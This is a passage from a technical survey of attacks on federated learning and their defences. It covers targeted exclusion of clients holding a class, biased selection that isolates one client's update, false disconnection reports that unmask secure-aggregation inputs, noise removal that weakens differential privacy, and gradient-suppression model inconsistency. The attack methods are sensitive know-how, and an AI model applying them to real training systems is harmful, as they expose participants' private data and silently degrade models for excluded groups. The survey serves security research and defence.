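The experiments used 100 clients for EMNIST and 60 each for DBPedia and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The server picked 10 clients at random in every round. Only 9, 12 or 15 clients held any examples of the target class (always 15 for FashionMNIST and DBPedia), and those examples made up 50% or 60% of these clients' data. Each result is an average over four trials.

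The table gives the final accuracy on the target class when 15 clients hold it, after 100 rounds for EMNIST and 200 for the other datasets. When traffic was encrypted, the attacker watched for 30 rounds before it dropped anything.

| Dataset | No attack | 5 random clients dropped | 5 chosen clients dropped, encrypted traffic | 5 chosen clients dropped, plain traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 74% |
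| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% |

On DBPedia, the targeted attack reduced accuracy on the class almost to zero, while dropping five random clients had no visible effect, because five random clients out of 60 include only 1.25 holders on average. Even dropping 15 random clients left accuracy at 45%. An attacker that knew all the holders from the start and dropped five of them reduced accuracy to 6%, no better than the attacker with encrypted traffic, so the gap between 6% and 1% is probably noise.

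Accuracy was much harder to reduce on EMNIST. With plain traffic, the attacker had to drop ten clients to reduce accuracy to 50% and fifteen to reduce it to 2%. With encrypted traffic, dropping fifteen clients left it at 71%, presumably because many of them did not hold the targeted class.

Low accuracy after a fixed number of rounds could mean that the model is learning slowly or that it is converging to a worse solution. On EMNIST, with five clients dropped and unencrypted traffic, accuracy rose from 50% at round 50 to 74% at round 100, so slower learning may account for much of the damage. On DBPedia, accuracy fell from 10% at round 100 to 1% at round 200, which suggests that the model was converging to a worse solution.

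It may seem odd that losing five holders does so much damage when ten remain. A small change to the earlier numerical model shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be a parameter that helps the model recognise the target class. Each holder has the loss $\tfrac12(u-4)^2$, and each other client has the loss $\tfrac18u^2$, a weak pull towards 0, because the others have no use for the class. If the server counts $a$ holders and $b$ others, the parameter settles at

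$$u=\frac{4a}{a+b/4}.$$

Suppose the model recognises the class when $u$ is above 2. With 15 holders and 45 others, $u$ is 2.29, so the model recognises the class. If the server drops five of the holders, $u$ falls to 1.88 and the model no longer does. Dropping five clients at random leaves the ratio of holders to others unchanged on average, so $u$ stays at about 2.29.

The honest model is only just above the threshold in these results, so they illustrate the mechanism but not the typical size of its effect. A moderate shift can make a model stop recognising a class that it barely recognised before. But accuracy on FashionMNIST started at nearly the same level as on DBPedia and fell much less, so closeness to the threshold can't fully explain the drop.

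The paper's introduction gives a different headline figure, a fall from 87% to 17% on a text task. It also comes from DBPedia with five of fifteen holders dropped, but for another target class (the one numbered 1), with 300 rounds and plain traffic. With encrypted traffic, the same class fell to 22%. It fell to 32% when Severi and colleagues ran the attack on a system where the server sees only sums, which changes what the defender knows but not what the attacker knows. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the results vary between sets of four trials.

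### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy on the target class fell from 87% to 17%, but accuracy on the full test set fell only from 96% to 91%. The 14 classes are the same size, so a 70-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by $70/14=5$ points. This accounts for the whole drop, so average accuracy on the other 13 classes did not change.

If a group makes up a share $s$ of the test data and accuracy on that group falls by $\Delta$, overall accuracy falls by $s\Delta$. For a group that makes up one test example in a thousand, a 70-point fall would lower overall accuracy by 0.07 points, which nobody would notice.

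Severi and colleagues report an average drop in overall accuracy of 3.88% with plain traffic and about 1% with encrypted traffic. Their later tables give slightly different averages of 3.2 points with plain traffic and 1.3 with encrypted traffic, taken over all fifteen combinations of dataset, target class and number of holders. An engineer might attribute drops of either size to a poor choice of learning rate.

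In the one-parameter example, excluding one unusual client among a thousand barely matters. The model already fit that client poorly, because a single number had to suit everybody. A neural network has enough parameters to fit a small group well without making the model worse for others, so excluding the group can hurt it much more, even though the average loss still barely changes.

Testing each class separately would expose the attack on DBPedia. The attack is harder to detect when the target group has no label in the test data, which might be true of speakers of a dialect or patients with a rare condition. The server's operator often runs the tests too, and could leave out the bad result. Clients that hold the target class can test the model on their own data, but like the fourth client in the earlier example, they can't tell from a poor result whether the server excluded them.

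Misbehaving clients can exploit the same weakness. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, describe a client that deliberately trains a biased model and sends it to the server. They report that a single malicious client can increase bias by up to 90% while maintaining global accuracy. Unlike this client, which must evade the server's defences, a server that excludes a group has no defences to evade.

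### How much error a given amount of dropping can cause

The experiments cover a few datasets and one way of choosing victims. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, ask how bad the result can get with any choice. In their model an honest server samples clients at random, and an adversary that knows everything so far then silences some of them. It may remove up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the data expected in the round, and it can pick new victims every time. (A journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, calls these client silence attacks.)

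They measure the error by the squared gradient of the overall loss, as in the earlier results on partial participation. Let $G^2$ measure how much the clients' gradients differ, and $\sigma^2$ the noise from training on small batches. In the worst case, the best possible algorithm ends with an error between

$$\frac{\varepsilon(G^2+\sigma^2)}{8}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8\,\varepsilon(G^2+\sigma^2).$$

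The lower bound applies to every algorithm and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Simple variants of FedAvg achieve the upper bound without knowing $\varepsilon$, but the constant 8 holds only when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1%. The constant grows for larger $\varepsilon$, and five clients out of 60 correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8%.

Permanently excluding one group is close to the worst that such an adversary can do. Take losses like those in the four-client example, and suppose that the excluded group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients and all the others agree with each other. The squared gradient at the shifted limit is then exactly

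$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,G^2 .$$

For the four clients, $\varepsilon$ is 1/4 and $G^2$ is 3, which again gives 1. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the value is about $\varepsilon G^2$, so an adversary that keeps changing which clients it drops could do more damage only by a constant factor.

A malicious server's $\varepsilon$ is limited only by what the clients would notice or tolerate. Google's system invites more phones than it needs, so it leaves out about 23% of them on an ordinary day. If the server could choose which phones to leave out, it could exclude a much larger share than the attackers on DBPedia needed. The bounds also apply to the average loss, so a small group can suffer a large loss even when the bound is small.

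### Dropping the most valuable clients instead

An attacker could also go after the clients that contribute most to the model in general. Qian, Shen and colleagues, in *DROPFL*, a poster presented at a conference in 2024, do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. If $v(S)$ measures how good a model the group $S$ produces together, the Shapley value of client $i$ among $K$ clients is

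$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

which is the improvement that client $i$ brings when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the clients could join.

Their attacker, again not the server, controls the upload channels of some compromised clients. It can read and block these clients' updates but can't change them. In each round it estimates the value of each compromised client's data and prefers to drop the clients with the most valuable data. In one setting, where the clients' data differed strongly, the attack reduced test accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. Under attack, the model also needed more rounds to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits.

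The loss of 3.3 points is in overall accuracy, so it should be compared with the average losses of 1% to 4% on DBPedia rather than with the larger loss on the target class there. The attacks also have different aims. An attacker that ranks clients by their general value harms everybody a little, and someone who watches overall accuracy has some chance of noticing. Ranking clients by their value for one class puts nearly all the harm on one group.

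Dropping clients by Shapley value still reduced accuracy more than dropping them at random. With q-FedAvg, a variant of FedAvg that gives more weight to clients with high losses, the difference was 3.17%. The attacker could choose only among compromised clients that the server had selected, whereas a malicious server could rank every client.

### An experiment in which the server is the attacker

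In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested targeted exclusion by the server itself. Their server combines updates inside secure hardware, so its operator cannot read or alter them. The operator can still withhold messages from the hardware, or reset it to an earlier saved state and make it repeat a step.

This lets the operator identify clients faster than by waiting for them to turn up. It can run the same round with and without some clients and compare the resulting models. Wu and colleagues say that repeating this would gradually reveal which clients hold which data, although their main experiment assumes that the attacker already knows.

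On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the attacker excluded clients with pictures of trucks. The final model recognised 12.5% of trucks, hardly better than guessing. With a defence that spreads the aggregation over several servers, so that no single server can drop an update unnoticed, it recognised 84.0%. On a second dataset the figures were 15.2% and 81.6%. When the attacker instead dropped updates at random, leaving 20 clients per round instead of 50, overall accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 74.0% on the second dataset. With the defence, it was 86.6% and 82.4%.

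So targeted exclusion again does far more harm to its victims than random exclusion does to the average. The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the paper describes its set-up unreliably. It gives 30 rounds of training in one place and 500 or 1,000 in another, and it says its second dataset, FEMNIST, contains pictures of clothing, when it actually contains handwriting. It also gives no overall accuracy for the targeted attack. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were equally common in the test data and the other nine were unaffected, the failure on trucks would have lowered overall accuracy by about 7 points.

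All these results come from fairly small classifiers. The one for DBPedia is a small convolutional network on top of pretrained word vectors, so we can't infer from it how much worse a large language model would get at a minority language if the server dropped the clients that hold it. A pretrained model might already handle the language before federated training starts, in which case exclusion could only withhold further improvement.

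### A defence that the server has to run

Severi and colleagues' defence uses the attacker's own method. The server runs the identification procedure, finds the $k_S$ clients that help most with a class it wants to protect, and selects them more often. With $n$ clients and a factor $\lambda$, which they set to 2, the selection probabilities for each draw are

$$p_{\text{helpful}}=\frac{\lambda}{n},\qquad p_{\text{other}}=\frac{n-k_S\lambda}{n(n-k_S)} .$$

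If the server names 15 out of 60 clients, it picks each of them three times as often as any of the others.

Against the network attacker, the defence raised accuracy on the DBPedia class from 17% to 96%, above the 87% measured before the attack. The class had been under-represented to begin with, and the ten remaining clients that held it, included twice as often, counted for more than the original fifteen. On EMNIST, the attack had cut accuracy on one digit held by nine clients from 92% to 25%, and the defence raised it to 76%. When the server saw only sums of updates, accuracy on the DBPedia class again reached 96%.

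The defence works only if the server still receives updates from some of the clients that hold the class. In these tests, the number of clients the attacker dropped was only one third or two thirds of the number that held the class. If an attacker blocked every client with the class, selecting those clients more often would achieve nothing. Severi and colleagues suggest that the server could then recruit new clients with similar data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who treat dropout mainly as something that malicious clients do, recommend tracking which clients disappear and when. They warn that a medical model could serve minority patients badly if the clients that represent them drop out.

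All of this assumes that the server is trying to keep the class in training. A malicious server can skip the defence, and it also keeps the log of which clients disappeared. It can use the identification procedure to find exactly the clients it would exclude. With $\lambda=0$, the formula sets the selection probability of the 15 identified clients to zero and raises every other client's from 1/60 to 1/45, without the clients seeing either probability.

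## Rigged selection and false reports of disconnection

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so how well it hides one client's update depends on which others are in the sum. Besides dropping the clients that hold one class of data, which hurts the people left out, a malicious server can therefore exclude honest clients to read the update of one that remains.

### Sums that give one client away

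Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, describe a "biased selection attack" that leaves the cryptography alone. The server follows the training protocol except when it chooses the participants. It selects the victim $v$ together with a group $U$ of clients that it controls, and secure aggregation correctly returns the sum $S$ of their updates. The server already knows every update in the sum except one, so it subtracts:

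$$x_v=S-\sum_{u\in U}x_u .$$

In protocols that require the selected clients to exchange messages with each other, the server can't select the victim alone, but it can invent the other clients. This is even easier if the protocol doesn't use signatures. *OPA* (2024), which proposes a protocol where each client sends a single message per sum, warns that a server could then encrypt a zero on behalf of every client but one, making the "sum" that client's update.

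The server doesn't need to control much of the population either. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, 1,000 are still dishonest, and a round usually takes only a few hundred participants. A server that chooses freely could fill every place but one with its own clients.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version that needs no colluding clients. The server selects the victim and some other clients in one round, then sends the same model to only those others in the next round. The others should return roughly what they returned before, so the difference between the two sums is roughly the victim's update. In the four-client example, the gradients at $\theta=1$ are 1, 1, 1 and $-3$. The sum is 0 with the fourth client and 3 without it, so the difference is $-3$. From this the server can infer that $c_4=4$, which fully describes the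 fourth client's data.

Real clients don't return exactly the same model twice because they train on random batches, so the difference between the sums contains some error. Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on 50 clients with about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each, with the server picking six clients per round. After 100 rounds, when the model had converged, they extracted a victim's model and used it to guess whether particular pictures were in the victim's training data. They were right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. They didn't run the same test on the shared model, which the server has anyway, so it's unclear how much of this success came from isolating the victim.

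The attack should also get weaker as rounds get larger. If the clients' random errors are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of other clients, so it would be about ten times as large with 499 others as with five. A phone that took part in one round is also unlikely to be available for the next. This version therefore seems most dangerous in small groups of organisations, while the version with colluding clients works at any size.

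### A lottery that the clients can check

Jiang and colleagues' system, Lotto, lets clients draw lots themselves using a verifiable random function. The function takes a client's secret key and the round number, and returns a random-looking number and a proof that anyone with the client's public key can check. Only one output has a valid proof for each key and round number, so a client can't keep drawing until it likes the result. A separate registry issues the keys and publishes the public ones, which stops the server from impersonating honest clients.

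Let $N$ be the population size that the server announces, $n$ the number of places in the round, and $\beta_i$ client $i$'s random number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The client becomes a candidate if

$$\beta_i<\frac{\alpha n}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is about 1.3, so that there are usually enough candidates. The server picks $n$ of them and sends each one the full list of participants with their numbers and proofs. Every participant checks the proofs, the length of the list and the announced population, then signs the list. The server passes the signatures on, and a participant that finds a signature on a different list aborts.

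Clients refuse to take part if the announced population, $N$, is below a minimum, $N_{\min}$. Otherwise, the server could announce a tiny $N$, which would raise the cut-off until all its colluders qualified.

With these checks, a dishonest client gets into the round with a probability of at most $p=\alpha n/N_{\min}$. If the population contains $D$ dishonest clients, the number $m$ that take part satisfies

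$$\Pr[m>k]\le\sum_{i=k+1}^{D}\binom{D}{i}p^i(1-p)^{D-i}.$$

The bound holds even if the server throws out honest candidates, since that doesn't create any dishonest ones. In Jiang and colleagues' example, 1,000 of the 200,000 clients are dishonest, and each round has 200 places. Here $p$ is 0.0013, so a round has 1.3 dishonest candidates on average. The probability that more than ten (5% of the places) get in is about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. Without Lotto, the server could fill 199 of the 200 places with dishonest clients.

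That probability is for one round. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Gboard run, it adds up to at most 0.0004. The server can also abandon a round after seeing the candidates and start another, so abandoned rounds must be counted too. The published protocol has a small gap because it rejects round numbers that the server has already used but doesn't require consecutive ones. Colluding clients know their own secret keys, so they could calculate which future round numbers suit them, and the server could skip to one of those. Requiring consecutive numbers would fix this.

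Lotto adds little time to training. In tests with 700 clients and 70 participants per round, an average round of training on handwriting took 3.82 minutes instead of 3.46, about 10% longer. Training on photographs slowed by a similar amount, and training a language model did not slow. The time a participant spent on a round rose by up to 40%, but participants work in parallel with the server, so this hardly delayed the round. Network traffic rose by less than 1%.

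### Choosing clients by speed or data quality

Some systems don't select clients at random. Oort, the method that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison, prefers clients that respond quickly and whose training losses suggest that the model can still learn from their data. Clients can't check each other's measurements, so the server could make them up to favour its colluders. The colluders could also use fast machines to improve their chances of selection, and then the measurements would be true.

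Lotto approximates such methods by letting the server discard the worst part of the population before the lottery. In the worst case the server discards only honest clients, so if 5% of the population is dishonest and the server discards 75%, the dishonest share rises to $5/25=20\%$. The clients use $N_{\min}$ to limit how much of the population the server can discard.

In the experiments, the server discarded every client in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. Training then reached its target 1.6 to 3.0 times as fast as with random selection. It was about as fast as with Oort on one task and 1.1 times as fast on the other two. Jiang and colleagues concede that the approximation is poor when most clients are bad, because the lottery then mostly picks bad ones.

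This makes exclusion much easier, though. At most 5% of the clients were in the bottom 20% on both measures, so the rule discarded at least $20+20-5=35\%$ of the population. The participants can check the size of the remaining population but not why any client was discarded. A server could say that it had removed slow phones when it had removed the speakers of a minority language.

### When the server ignores a client that was drawn

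Random selection doesn't prevent exclusion either. With 260 candidates for 200 places, the server has to turn away 60. The protocol requires it to choose them at random, but no client can verify that it did. It can turn away the same group in every round, as long as the group makes up no more than about 23% of the population. If the clients accept an $N_{\min}$ of half the true population, the server can announce that number, get 520 candidates and turn away 62% of them. If it first discards 35% of the population for supposedly poor quality and then turns away 23% of the candidates, it can permanently exclude half of all clients.

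Jiang and colleagues know that the server has this power, and one of their proofs relies on its ability to "simply ignore clients". They guarantee that not too many dishonest clients are selected, which is what privacy requires. They also argue that a server is unlikely to damage a model whose training it pays for, but this has the same weaknesses as the "rational model manager" argument.

A client that the server turns away knows that it won the lottery, but this is weak evidence that the server is dishonest. In the example with 200,000 clients, a client wins about four times in 3,000 rounds. Even with an honest server, about 6,000 clients (3%) would win at least once and never get a place.

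The protocol of Nguyen and colleagues does give such a client a remedy. It also uses a lottery with verifiable random functions, but the server has to commit to a list of participants on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. A client that won but isn't on the list can post proof of its win on the blockchain, whose rules then force the server to add it. To do this, the client needs a way to reach the blockchain that the server can't block. Every honest client therefore has almost exactly the same chance of being selected. With a million registered clients, the computation takes a client about 0.03 seconds per round.

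A place on the list only gets the client into the round. The server can still claim that it disconnected.

### Why each client needs two masks

The effect of a false report of disconnection depends on how clients mask their updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) starts with masks shared between pairs of clients. Each pair agrees on a secret seed and expands it into a long random vector. One client adds the vector to its update and the other subtracts it, so the vector cancels out of the sum.

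If a client disconnects before it uploads its masked update, its vectors stay in the other clients' uploads and corrupt the sum. So every client splits its secret key into shares in advance and gives one to each client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. When a client disconnects, the server asks the others for their shares, rebuilds the key and computes the leftover vectors.

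Suppose a client called Eve uploads her masked update and the server falsely reports that she has disconnected. The other clients then send the server their shares of her key, which let it remove every mask from her upload and read her update. This can even happen by accident, when an upload arrives just after the server has stopped waiting for it. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) conceded that a single set of masks is therefore unsafe even with an honest-but-curious server.

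Their answer is to add another mask. Each client $u$ picks a private seed $b_u$, which it also splits into shares, and uploads

$$y_u=x_u+G(b_u)+\sum_{v>u}G(s_{u,v})-\sum_{v<u}G(s_{u,v}),$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that $u$ and $v$ have in common and $G$ expands a seed into a vector. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so the result looks completely random.

At the end of the round, the server must report whether each client stayed or left. If client $u$ stayed, the others send their shares of $b_u$, and the common masks cancel in the sum. If it left, they send their shares of its key. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client. So if the server tells everybody that Eve has left, it can remove her common masks, but $G(b_{\text{Eve}})$ still hides her update.

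The problem recurs in later work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic learning methods, repeats the warning that a server could falsely mark a client as disconnected and then unmask its update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) assigns unmasking to a group of helpers and must handle a server that falsely lists honest helpers as disconnected.

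### Telling some clients that Eve left and others that she stayed

Two masks do not protect a client's update if the server can tell different clients different things. Suppose five clients, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve, all follow the protocol, and the threshold is $t=2$. The server tells Alice and Bob that Eve has left, and gets two shares of her key. It tells Carol and Dan that she stayed, and gets two shares of her private seed. It can now remove both masks from Eve's update, although each client has sent only one kind of share.

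With $t=3$ this doesn't work, because the server would need three shares of each kind and five clients can only supply five shares. In general, let there be $n$ clients, of which $m$ collude with the server. The $n-m$ honest clients supply one share each and the colluders supply both kinds, so the server gets at most

$$(n-m)+2m=n+m$$

shares. It needs $2t$. The attack is therefore impossible if

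$$2t>n+m .$$

If one of the five clients colludes with the server, a threshold of 3 is no longer enough, since $6$ isn't greater than $5+1$. If Alice colludes, she supplies one share of each kind. The server tells Bob and Carol that Eve has left, and tells Dan and Eve that Eve stayed. It then has three shares of each kind, including Eve's share of her own seed, which the protocol has her send. A threshold of 4 prevents this.

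This matches the 2017 paper, whose theorem on privacy against a malicious server requires $2t>n+m$. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1$ against a server acting alone, and at least $\lfloor 2n/3\rfloor+1$ against a server that colludes with up to $\lceil n/3\rceil-1$ clients. For five clients, these minimum thresholds are 3 and 4.

Lotto helps keep $m$ small enough for the condition to hold. In the example with 200,000 clients and a threshold above 53% of participants, the probability that the server can unmask somebody in a given round is below $8.9\times10^{-6}$, whereas a server that chose the participants itself could do so in every round.

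### The signed list of survivors

The condition prevents the server from removing both of Eve's masks, but on its own it doesn't guarantee a large sum. Suppose again that all five clients are honest and $t=3$, and that each client cooperates as long as the server reports at least three survivors. The server could tell them the following:

| Client | Clients it believes have left |
|---|---|
| Alice | Carol, Eve |
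| Bob | Dan, Eve |
| Carol | Dan, Eve |
| Dan | Carol |
| Eve | Carol, Dan |

Three clients believe that Carol has left, three that Dan has and three that Eve has, so the server can rebuild all three keys. Everyone believes that Alice and Bob stayed. The server learns the sum of Alice's and Bob's updates, although every client thinks that the sum covers at least three people. The gap can be much wider in larger groups. With 101 clients and a threshold of 51, the server can still lie in a way that gives it the sum of only two updates.

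To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues added a round in which the clients check that the server sent them all the same list of survivors. Each survivor signs the list it received, and the server forwards the signatures. A client sends its shares only if it sees at least $t$ valid signatures on a list identical to its own.

The same counting argument applies to signatures. Each honest client signs one list and each colluder may sign two, so any two lists have at most $n+m$ signatures between them. Each list needs $t$ signatures, so if $2t>n+m$, only one list can get enough. That list contains at least $t$ clients, so the sum includes the updates of at least $t-m$ honest ones.

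The 2016 protocol had no signed list and needed a threshold of $2n/3$ against a server that sends clients inconsistent false reports of disconnection, even without colluders. Bonawitz and colleagues left the analysis for later, but the example suggests a reason for this threshold. Each client accepts at most $n-t$ reports of disconnection, and the server needs $t$ clients to accept a report before it can remove the client named in it, so it can remove at most $n(n-t)/t$ clients. At $t=2n/3$ this limit is $n/2$, so at least half the clients stay in the sum, as the paper requires.

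Signatures are only useful if the clients know each other's real public keys. Otherwise the server could pretend to be all the other clients, and Eve would send the server all the shares of her secrets. The 2017 protocol therefore requires either a trusted registry of keys or a server that behaves honestly when it first passes the keys on. Bonawitz and colleagues left the signatures and the extra round out of their timing tests, although they expected them to add only slight overhead.

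### A lie that every client hears

The signed list proves that the clients all received the same list, but the list may still be false. If the server tells the other clients that Eve has left, they will sign a list without her, and her update will stay secret but be left out of the result. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that their protocol protects privacy, and their proof has to allow for a server that decides who "dropped out" after it has received the masked updates. *OPA* has the same limitation, since a malicious server can drop an honest client's input after receiving it.

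The threshold does limit how many clients the server can exclude in this way, because the server needs $t$ survivors and so can exclude at most $n-t$ clients. With 100 clients, that is 49 at the lowest threshold recommended against a server acting alone, and 33 at the lowest recommended against collusion. A higher threshold would reduce the number of clients the server could falsely report as disconnected, but rounds would fail more often when clients really disconnect. Since 6% to 10% of the phones in Google's system dropped out on average, a threshold of 80 might be workable there, and would limit the server to excluding 20 clients.

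Eve will notice that nobody asked her to sign anything, but she has no receipt showing that her upload arrived on time. If the clients are hospitals, she can ask the others for the signed list and see that the server reported her as missing, but the server can still blame the network. She would need proof of whether the server received and counted her update, and these signatures don't provide it.

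### Excluding clients also removes their noise

Exclusion can harm the remaining clients even when the server never isolates an update, because the sum of their updates reveals something about each of them. Differential privacy limits what the sum reveals by adding random noise. It guarantees that adding or removing one client's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small probability $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means better privacy.

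If the clients don't trust the server to add the noise, each of them can add a share. For example, if ten clients need noise with a total variance of 100 for $\varepsilon=0.3$, each adds noise with a variance of 10. If the server excludes three of them, it removes their noise along with their updates, and the total variance falls to 70. For a single release with normally distributed noise and $\varepsilon$ below 1, the standard formula makes $\varepsilon$ inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so $\varepsilon$ rises to $0.3/\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.36$.

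Colluding clients make this worse, because they can leave out their noise or tell the server what it was.

| Whose noise protects the sum | Variance | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten clients | 100 | 0.30 |
| Seven, after the server excludes three | 70 | 0.36 |
| Four, if three of those seven collude | 40 | 0.47 |
| Only the victim, if the server controls the other nine | 10 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 7 and three colluders, $2t>n+m$ holds, since 14 is greater than 13, so the third row is the worst the server can achieve through false reports. The last row requires rigged selection.

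The loss can be larger over many rounds. Jiang and colleagues calculated it for 50 rounds of training with 70 participants each. When 40% of the participants added no noise, $\varepsilon$ rose from a planned 6 to 11.8, which raised the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 400 to more than 130,000. In their example with 200,000 clients, $\varepsilon$ was 1.8 with Lotto and 265 if the server could choose the participants, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

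*Dordis* (2022) compensates for missing noise by having clients add more than they need, then remove the excess once the dropouts are known. To allow for three dropouts, each of the ten clients would add noise with a variance of $100/7\approx14.3$. If nobody drops out, they remove the excess variance of about 43.

This works only if the server truthfully reports who dropped out. If the server leaves three clients out of the sum but tells the others that all ten stayed, each of the seven removes 4.3 too much variance, and the total is 70 again. The clients can avoid this by taking the number of survivors from the signed list, because the masks cancel only in the sum over exactly the clients on that list. They could also add enough noise for the worst case and never remove any. With a threshold of 7 and up to three colluders, each client would need a variance of $100/4=25$. When all ten clients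 are honest and stay, the total is 250 instead of 100, so the standard deviation of the noise in the model's update is 58% larger than necessary.

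## Sending different models to isolate one client's update

Signed lists of survivors and high thresholds assure clients that a sum covers many of them, but the server can still influence what goes into the sum because each client computes its update from the model it receives. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can read one client's update by sending the other clients a different model, without breaking the cryptography, inventing clients or lying about who disconnected.

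### Why a perfect protocol does not help

Cryptographers judge a secure aggregation protocol by comparing it with an ideal one, in which a trusted third party collects the inputs privately, adds them up and announces only the total. A protocol is secure if the server learns no more from it than from the third party. This definition allows the server to learn anything it can infer from the total, and it assumes that the server can't influence the honest clients' inputs.

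In federated learning that assumption is false. A client's input is its update, which depends on its data and on the parameters it received. Write $\Delta_k(w)$ for the update that client $k$ computes from parameters $w$. If the server sends parameters $w_k$ to client $k$, it learns

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k(w_k),$$

and it chooses every $w_k$. Suppose there are parameters $\tilde w$ for which the update is zero whatever data a client holds. The server sends $\tilde w$ to everyone except a target client $v$, which gets the real model $w$, and the sum becomes $S=\Delta_v(w)$. The third party has added correctly and kept every input secret, but the total is one client's update.

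This attack works with any number of clients because the other clients' updates are all zero and add nothing to the sum. Subtracting the sums of two rounds, by contrast, gives a noisier estimate of the client's update as the groups get larger. The server also doesn't need colluding clients, so choosing participants by a fair lottery doesn't prevent the attack.

Pasquini and colleagues used the threat model of Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol, in which the server is malicious but the clients know each other's real public keys. The 2017 paper's theorem covers the aggregation but not the training around it, and Pasquini and colleagues did not refute it. They criticized people for assuming that combining the two was safe.

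### A sum in which three of four updates are zero

Pasquini and colleagues call the simpler of their two attacks gradient suppression. The following example illustrates it with four clients and a two-parameter model.

| Client | Update with an honest server | Update under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 (the target) | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
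| Sum | (5, 1) | (3, −2) |

Countless sets of four vectors add up to (5, 1), so the honest sum reveals little about client 4. Under attack, the other three updates are zeros, so the sum is client 4's update. The masks hide these zeros like any other numbers, so each upload still looks random to the server.

The gradient measures how much the loss changes with each parameter. If part of a neural network gives the same output for every input, small changes to the parameters that feed into it don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero. This sometimes happens by accident in training, but a server can also cause it deliberately. Pasquini and colleagues show that this works in almost any type of network. The only parameters whose gradients don't become zero are a set of constants in the last layer, which make up about 1,000 of the 25 million parameters in ResNet50, a common image classifier.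 They found that the server could ignore these and still reconstruct pictures from the target's gradient.

With FedAvg, a client whose gradient is zero at every step returns the model it received, so the sum is

$$(n-1)\,\tilde w+w_v ,$$

where $w_v$ is the target's trained model. The server knows $\tilde w$ and subtracts it $n-1$ times.

The attack takes one round per target, so a server would need $n$ rounds to get every client's update. It could spread these rounds among honest ones. An earlier attack that Pasquini and colleagues discuss needed many rounds in which the server sent the same model and the clients used the same data. Unlike that attack, this one works against a phone that takes part only once.

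Gradient suppression gives the server the individual client update it would have seen without secure aggregation. The server must still reconstruct the client's data from that update, and researchers disagree about how well this works in practice.

### Clients that take part and count for nothing

For the other clients, the attack amounts to exclusion. In the earlier one-parameter example, client $k$'s gradient is zero when the server sends it the value $c_k$. Suppose the shared model has reached the right answer, 1, and the server sends 0 to the first three clients and 1 to the fourth. The gradients are then 0, 0, 0 and $-3$, and the server infers that $c_4=4$. (In this example, the server has to know the first three clients' data to suppress their gradients. With a neural network it doesn't.)

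The server could now apply the mean gradient, $-0.75$, with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves the model to 1.075, as if only the fourth client had data. Ten honest rounds then reduce the error to 0.026. The server could also discard the round and send out the old model again, which takes a little extra time but leaves no error. Under FedAvg, it shouldn't simply average the returned models, because after one local step the clients return 0, 0, 0 and 1.3, whose average is 0.325. In a real network, averaging so many deliberately disabled models would probably ruin the shared model.

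The records of the round would not reveal this exclusion. The first three clients trained, uploaded their updates on time and, unlike clients falsely reported as disconnected, signed the list of survivors. The server could even give a valid proof that it had counted every update, because it did count them. Such a proof gives a client little assurance unless the client also knows that it trained the right model.

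The threshold doesn't limit this kind of exclusion either, so with 100 clients the server can suppress the updates of 99. Even under secure aggregation, a server that already knows which clients it wants to exclude could also use inconsistent models to cancel their influence, rather than to spy. For example, if it sends the fourth client the value 4 in every round and treats the others honestly, the mean gradient is $\tfrac34\theta$ and the model settles at 0, the same limit as when the server drops the fourth client's update.

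### A yes-or-no question in two parameters

A client can easily notice that its whole gradient is zero, so the second attack, the canary gradient, suppresses only a tiny part of the update. The server uses this part to learn one fact about the target's data. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, it was two parameters, or 0.0007% of the network.

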